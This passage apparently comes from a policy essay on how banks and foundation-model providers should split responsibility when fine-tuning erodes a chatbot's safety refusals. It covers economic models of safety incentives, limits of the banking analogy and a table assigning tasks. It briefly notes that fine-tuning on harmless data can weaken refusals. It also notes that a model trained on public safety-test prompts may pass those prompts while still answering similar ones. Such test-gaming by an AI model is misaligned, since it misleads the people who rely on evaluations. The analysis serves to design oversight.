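| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 is slightly below the safety level the companies would have reached without any rule. But the provider knows the firm must reach 0.49 anyway, so it stops spending on safety. The firm pays for all of it, and the final product is slightly less safe. Suitable minimums for both companies double the safety level and raise both profits, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the fine-tuning firm alone will backfire.

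The analysis assumes that fine-tuning never makes a model less safe, so it leaves out the problem at issue here. But even with a simple correction for this, a minimum safety level that applies only to the firm still gives the provider an incentive to do less. Suppose fine-tuning first destroys 0.1 units of safety, which the firm must pay to restore. Without a rule, the companies reach a safety level of 0.40. With a minimum of 0.39 for the firm alone, the provider would cut its own level from 0.25 to about 0.05.

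A more serious limitation is that revenue in the game rises with safety. A bank's customers can't see its chatbot's refusal rate, so the market probably rewards safety much less than it does in the game. Large providers also have many customers outside banking, so a rule for banks alone might barely affect them. The game is still a good reason not to assume that stricter duties for banks would leave providers' efforts unchanged.

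Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, ask a different question, which is how competition and subsidies affect consumers. They model one provider that sells hosted fine-tuning to two competing firms. The provider sets its prices, each firm chooses how much data to train on, and then the firms set prices for their own products. If firm *i* trains on *V*ᵢ units of data, its product has quality

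*q*ᵢ = *α* + *V*ᵢ,

where *α* is the quality of the original model. The provider's computing cost is *c*F*V*ᵢ² and the firm's cost of preparing the data is *c*V*V*ᵢ², so both rise faster than the amount of data.

In the paper's economic model, stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers, although it reduces the firms' profits and raises the provider's. Stronger price competition helps consumers only when *c*F + 2*c*V is high. When those costs are low, lower prices discourage so much fine-tuning that the loss of quality outweighs the saving. Subsidies for computing are worth their cost only when *c*F + 2*c*V is low enough and the subsidy isn't too large. The paper's policy advice partly contradicts these results. For example, it recommends subsidies in finance because data there is expensive to prepare, but the formal result supports subsidies only when such costs are low.

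Qian and colleagues' economic model has no variable for safety, harm or liability, and it treats all extra training data as an improvement. Their results therefore can't show who should test whether fine-tuning has weakened an AI model's refusals. But they suggest that subsidies and competition on quality would lead firms to fine-tune more, on more data. Guo and colleagues found with their adapters that more data can weaken refusals further, so a policy that benefits consumers in the economic model could make safety testing more necessary. The provider's profits in that model also rise with the amount of fine-tuning, which is a reason not to rely on the provider to restrict fine-tuning voluntarily.

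### Where the banking analogy fails

**Harm to outsiders.** When a bank's model underestimates loan defaults, the bank loses money, so it has a reason to check the model. When a chatbot stops refusing harmful requests, the harm may fall only on people outside the bank, and SR 26-2's definition of model risk largely excludes their losses. In the cost example, a bank that expected to bear less than 47% of the loss would skip its own test.

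A defender of the banking principle could reply that bank models have always been able to hurt other people, such as applicants wrongly refused a loan. Lawmakers responded with fair-lending laws, and banks went on validating their models. This is a good reply, but it implies that the bank's concern for its own finances is not enough to protect outsiders.

Supervisors' advice to reject a bad vendor is less useful when a bank has few to choose from, though the bank could still download open weights or not launch a chatbot. Even so, making each bank do everything itself is wasteful when they share a supplier. At the costs in the example, 50 banks would spend $1 million building and running the same general test, while the provider could test all 50 chatbots for $100,000.

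Reed and colleagues add that a provider serving much of an industry is a single point of failure. In July they expected Britain to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would partly subject them to financial regulation. A supervisor could then ask one provider how well its models' refusals hold up after fine-tuning, instead of asking every bank.

A bank that buys a traditional scorecard can often find out what kind of borrowers the vendor used to build it. Providers of foundation models disclose much less about their training data, and no bank could read trillions of tokens anyway. This matters less for lost refusals, because the bank can compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

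If the provider trained the model on the prompts in a public safety test, the model may refuse those prompts and still answer similar ones. The bank can't check whether the provider did this, so it should write some test prompts of its own and keep them private.

**Firms with no supervisor.** Unlike a bank, an online shop that fine-tunes the same model has no examiner and probably nobody who validates models. Williams and colleagues cite a count of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. No agency could supervise all their makers the way regulators supervise banks.

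For hosted models, the best solution is for the provider to run its general test automatically for every customer. This costs the provider little, and a small shop needs the test more than a large bank. For open weights, Williams and colleagues offer a useful comparison with US food law. The manufacturer of a food additive may never meet the companies that use it, so it must put adequate directions for use on the label. A provider could likewise publish a warning and a test with its weights. Some firms would ignore them, and only the prospect of paying damages would give those firms a reason to test. Relying on damages is the least satisfactory part of any division of responsibility, because in some cases nobody will check the model before it harms someone.

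### Who should do what

In the table, "law" means that a binding rule already assigns the task, at least in the place named. "Evidence" means that experiments show why the task is necessary or which company can do it. Evidence can't settle who ought to do a task, so many entries also rest on judgment. The table assumes an ordinary customer-service chatbot and a provider that hosts its own model. When another company hosts the model, that company should run the general test and keep its own filters working.

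| Task | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the original model's capabilities and limitations | Provider | Provider, though EU law exempts many free and open-source models | Law in the EU, judgment elsewhere |
| Warn that harmless data can weaken refusals | Provider | Provider, when it releases the weights | Evidence that it happens, judgment that the provider should warn |
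| Supply a general safety test and the original model's results | Provider | Provider | Judgment |
| Run the general test on both versions | Provider, which gives the bank the results | Bank | Evidence that losses are hard to predict, judgment on who tests |
| Write and run tests for banking risks | Bank | Bank | Evidence that general tests miss some of these risks, judgment on who tests |
| Keep filters and monitoring working | Provider for its own, bank for any it adds | Bank | Judgment, based on control |
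| Repair lost refusals | Provider if the repair changes the weights, otherwise bank | Bank | Evidence that most repairs need the weights |
| Test again after a repair | Provider for general harms, bank for banking risks | Bank | Evidence that repairs can backfire, judgment on who tests |
| Give notice of new versions and retirements | Provider | Provider announces new versions, bank decides whether to adopt them | Mostly judgment; EU law requires some notice in banks' contracts for critical services |
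| Approve the release and accept the remaining risk | Bank | Bank | Judgment |
| Answer to the bank's supervisor | Bank | Bank | Law |
| Refund customers for unauthorised electronic transfers | Bank, apart from the customer's small share | Bank, apart from the customer's small share | Law in the US |
| Compensate a customer whom a defective chatbot physically injures | Bank, and possibly provider | Bank; provider's position is unclear | Law in the EU, though no court has applied it to lost safeguards |
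| Bear the final cost between the two companies | The company that skipped its task | Bank, unless the provider hid a known weakness | Judgment; current contracts put most of the cost on the bank |
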